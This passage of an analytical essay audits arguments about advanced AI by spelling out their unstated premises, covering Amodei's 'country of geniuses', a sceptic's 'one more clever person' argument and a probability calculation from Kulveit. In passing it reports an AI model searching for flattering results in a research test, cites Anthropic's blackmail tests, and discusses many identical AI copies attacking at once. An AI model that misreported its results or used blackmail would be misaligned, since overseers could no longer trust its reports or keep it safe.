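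The method assumes that speakers are trying to be coherent and adds whatever premise would make them so, which means it can't distinguish a hidden assumption from an error in reasoning. The team also did not try to judge whether any premise was true. The speakers were guests on one podcast, and 88% of them were men, so they don't represent the public. All three models agreed at least 75% of the time, but models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people would be.

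A revised version of the analysis shows how much the results depend on the procedure. Yampolskiy's argument now has eight premises instead of 31, though for a somewhat different conclusion. In the earlier version, his dispute with LeCun came down to whether anyone can control advanced AI at all. In the revised version, it comes down to three more useful questions: whether AI will improve gradually, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide when there is no second chance. Because the list changed this much, it is one possible reconstruction of the argument rather than a record of what the speaker had in mind.

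Some of the general findings changed too. In the December version, optimists relied less on causal premises than pessimists did, but in the revision, optimists and pessimists on the same topic did not differ significantly in the kinds of premise they used.

### First audit: Amodei's country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei argued that AI could compress most of a century of progress in biology into a decade. The AI he stipulates is well above human level in skill. He compares it with Nobel Prize winners, whom it surpasses in most relevant fields, and it can do any task a person can do online, including directing laboratory equipment. He indicates the cost of running it only indirectly, by supposing that the computing resources used for training can run millions of copies. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

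Premise 1: A developer builds such an AI.

Premise 2: The developer can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Premise 3: The copies carry out long projects as smart employees would and collaborate as people do.

Premise 4: With so many more talented researchers, biology's major discoveries come at least ten times as fast, despite slow experiments and clinical trials.

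Conclusion: Biology makes 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei states more of the AI's non-human traits than most writers do. His definition includes copying and speed, and he says the outside world may limit how much the speed helps. The less obvious assumptions are in premise 3, where he describes the AI by comparing it to people.

| Premise | Trait it needs | How the essay treats the trait | What happens without it |
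|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Copying and speed | States both, with figures | Biology gains one brilliant scientist |
| 3 | Asking when unsure | States it, by comparison with an employee | Copies spend weeks on the wrong project |
| 3 | Honest reporting of results | Leaves it to the same comparison | People have to recheck everything |
| 3 | Copies that have different ideas | Compares them with human colleagues, and suggests specialised versions | Many copies pursue the same idea |
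| 3 | Acceptable motives | Assumes them openly | The country may be a threat |
| 4 | Enough laboratories | Supplies robots and human helpers, but gives no number | Ideas wait for a free bench |

When a thought experiment describes an AI as a "smart employee", readers will assume that it reports its results honestly. Claude Fable 5 searched for flattering results in Epoch AI's research test, which is a reason not to assume this. If the copies didn't report honestly, biologists would have to recheck their findings, and the research could go only as fast as the rechecking.

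The essay also needs copies of the AI that don't all have the same idea in biology, but copies that all reach the same judgment in the courts. In a later section on government, Amodei hopes that AI could make the law fairer because it can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". A developer could perhaps meet both needs by training specialised versions for research and running a single version in the courts, but this would answer the objection only with evidence that the specialised versions think differently.

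Amodei himself has since changed the inhabitants' motives. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, imagines the same country from the point of view of a national security adviser, whose first worry is what the country intends. The inhabitants' motives now range from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thinks the country may be the most serious threat to national security in a century. The inhabitants are about as clever as before, so the change from curing cancer to threatening the state comes almost entirely from their motives.

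The two essays are consistent because the 2024 one describes what happens "if everything goes right". Anyone who quotes its ten-year figure as a plain forecast leaves out that condition.

Replacing the AI with people draws attention to premise 4. If five million biologists of Nobel calibre arrived tomorrow, most of them would have nowhere to work. Even if the world's laboratories could run three times as many experiments as now, each experiment would also have to be about 3.3 times as productive for discoveries to come ten times as fast. Amodei might well accept that figure, since he expects AI to choose better experiments and invent better methods. The argument fails if the AI is replaced with a machine such as a very fast DNA sequencer, because Amodei specifies a virtual biologist who designs and directs research, not a tool for analysing data.

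His evidence that talent is what limits biology is suggestive. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, and scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone made it an editing tool. But people who have made one great discovery also tend to get the best-equipped laboratories. And the 25-year delay looks like a missed opportunity partly because the idea worked, so we can learn little from it about how many equally promising ideas would have failed. His reply on clinical trials is better supported, since regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months once the benefit was large and clear.

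In a later post, Amodei says we are likely to get the country of geniuses if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. This turns the stipulation into a forecast, so the geniuses' traits now need evidence. Scaling laws relate computing power to cognitive ability, so they support premise 1, but they don't show that the copies would report honestly or think differently from each other.

### Second audit: one more clever person

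A sceptic might argue in the other direction.

Premise 1: A human-level AI is as capable as one clever person.

Premise 2: One more clever person adds almost nothing to the dangers the world faces.

Premise 3: Anything as capable as a clever person is no more dangerous than one.

Conclusion: A human-level AI adds almost nothing to the dangers the world faces.

Premise 2 is true, since millions of clever people are born every year. A sceptic would probably not state premise 3, although the argument is invalid without it. Whether premise 3 is true depends on how closely the AI resembles a person in ways other than skill, as the table shows.

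| Version of the AI | Is it like one more clever person? |
|---|---|
| One copy with human speed and human motives, which a court can punish | Yes, almost by definition |
| The same, but without hands, and with a record of everything it writes | It is probably safer |
| One copy that has nothing to lose | Roughly, if a court can punish its operator |
| One copy that works a hundred times as fast | It is more like a hundred-person team, at least for work on a computer |
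| A million copies with unrelated dispositions | It is like a million newcomers |
| A million copies with one disposition | No |

Some of the traits missing from the sceptic's argument support the sceptic's case. An AI cannot stab anyone, and its operator can read its messages and stop it halfway through a sentence. Someone who lists only the frightening traits of software makes the same mistake as the sceptic, because they leave out the traits that count against their own conclusion.

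The last two rows can have the same expected number of attackers but pose different risks. Suppose each clever person has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophe. Among a million unrelated newcomers, the expected number of attackers is one, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and almost all of the others would help to stop that person. For a million copies with a single disposition, the expected number is also one, but only because there is a one-in-a-million chance that all of them attack together. Police forces are used to dealing with lone attackers but have never faced a million at once. The one-in-a-million figure is also an assumption about people, and Anthropic's blackmail tests are a reason not to apply it to AI.

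A sceptic may add that the developer could retrain the AI if it misbehaved. But a developer who can retrain the AI can also copy it, so the sceptic would be relying on the AI being software while still counting it as if it were a person.

Replacing the AI with a car helps to check this argument. One more car on the road adds almost no danger, but a new model with faulty brakes adds a great deal if it sells a million units. The sceptic who compares the AI with "one more clever person" considers only a single copy of it and overlooks the danger that many copies could share the same flaw.

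The argument is still a fair reply to anyone who fears a single copy at human speed, and it holds while high costs keep the number of copies small. Costs may not stay high for long. Epoch AI measured a thirteenfold yearly fall in prices, and if that rate applied to such a system, the budget for one copy would pay for about 2,200 copies after three years. A sceptic who wants a lasting conclusion therefore needs evidence about what limits the number of copies, or about their motives.

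### Demanding too much, and from the wrong people

Nobody can state every trait, so a critic who objects to every omission can reject any argument. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, his critique of economists, Kulveit accepts a narrow model if its author clearly states where it applies. He objects when someone presents the model's result as a forecast for the whole world, often in a summary or tweet that leaves out the conditions.

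Readers who check only the arguments they dislike may not notice their bias, because each of their criticisms may be correct. A reader who worries about AI will quickly see that a sceptic's argument overlooks the possibility of copying an AI, but may never ask whether a takeover story assumes free computing power. One remedy is to fill in the same table for an argument on one's own side, or to swap arguments with somebody who disagrees. A language model could write a first draft of the table, though it may well miss the same assumptions as the model the other side uses.

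Doubting every stated premise equally can be unfair. In the revised podcast study, pessimistic conclusions came with significantly more premises than optimistic ones. A critic who trusts an argument slightly less for each stated premise will therefore discount the pessimistic arguments more, even if the optimistic ones rely on just as many assumptions but leave some unstated.

### Ten assumptions at 60% each

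Kulveit's essay contains a short calculation that can encourage this kind of doubt. He defines a crucial consideration as one that "can flip the result". Suppose an analysis ignores ten of these, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. Then the analysis holds with a probability of

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%, which he takes to mean that it has basically no practical relevance.

The multiplication is correct only if the ten assumptions are independent, and in economics many of them probably are not. People keep owning capital, courts enforce contracts and governments collect taxes, all largely because human institutions still work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that these institutions survive, and that each assumption has a 95% chance of holding if they do and a 7.5% chance if they don't. Each assumption alone still has a 60% chance of holding, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075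 = 0.6. But the chance that all ten hold is now about 0.6 × 0.95¹⁰, or 36%, which is about sixty times Kulveit's figure.

Dependence can also make the true figure lower. Kulveit points out that some analyses rest on assumptions that are in tension, for instance that comparative advantage protects wages and that firms can replicate AI like any other capital. If two assumptions cannot both be true, the chance that all of them hold is zero. With ten assumptions at 60% each, the chance that all ten hold can be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on how they are related.

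The calculation also requires every failure to overturn the conclusion. "Can flip the result" is weaker than that. An assumption about who consumes the output might turn out to be false without affecting a forecast of growth, as one of Kulveit's readers argued. Let f be the chance that a failed assumption overturns the conclusion. If everything is independent, the conclusion survives all ten with a probability of

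(1 − 0.4f)¹⁰.

The table compares this with the case in which the assumptions depend on the same institutions.

| Chance that a failure overturns the conclusion (f) | Independent assumptions | Assumptions with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 11% | 47% |
| 25% | 35% | 56% |

None of these figures is the probability that the conclusion is true, because a conclusion can be right even if the analysis behind it fails. A figure of 0.6% is at most a reason to ignore the analysis. It doesn't support the opposite conclusion, which may also rest on ten assumptions.

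A better way to estimate the probability that all of an argument's assumptions hold is to estimate each one's probability given that the earlier ones hold, and to leave out assumptions the conclusion doesn't depend on. Kulveit's own estimates would benefit from this. In a comment under the essay, he puts the probability of the central assumptions at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu's paper and one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel's essay. He doesn't show how he reached either figure, so readers can't tell which assumptions he counted or whether he treated them as independent.
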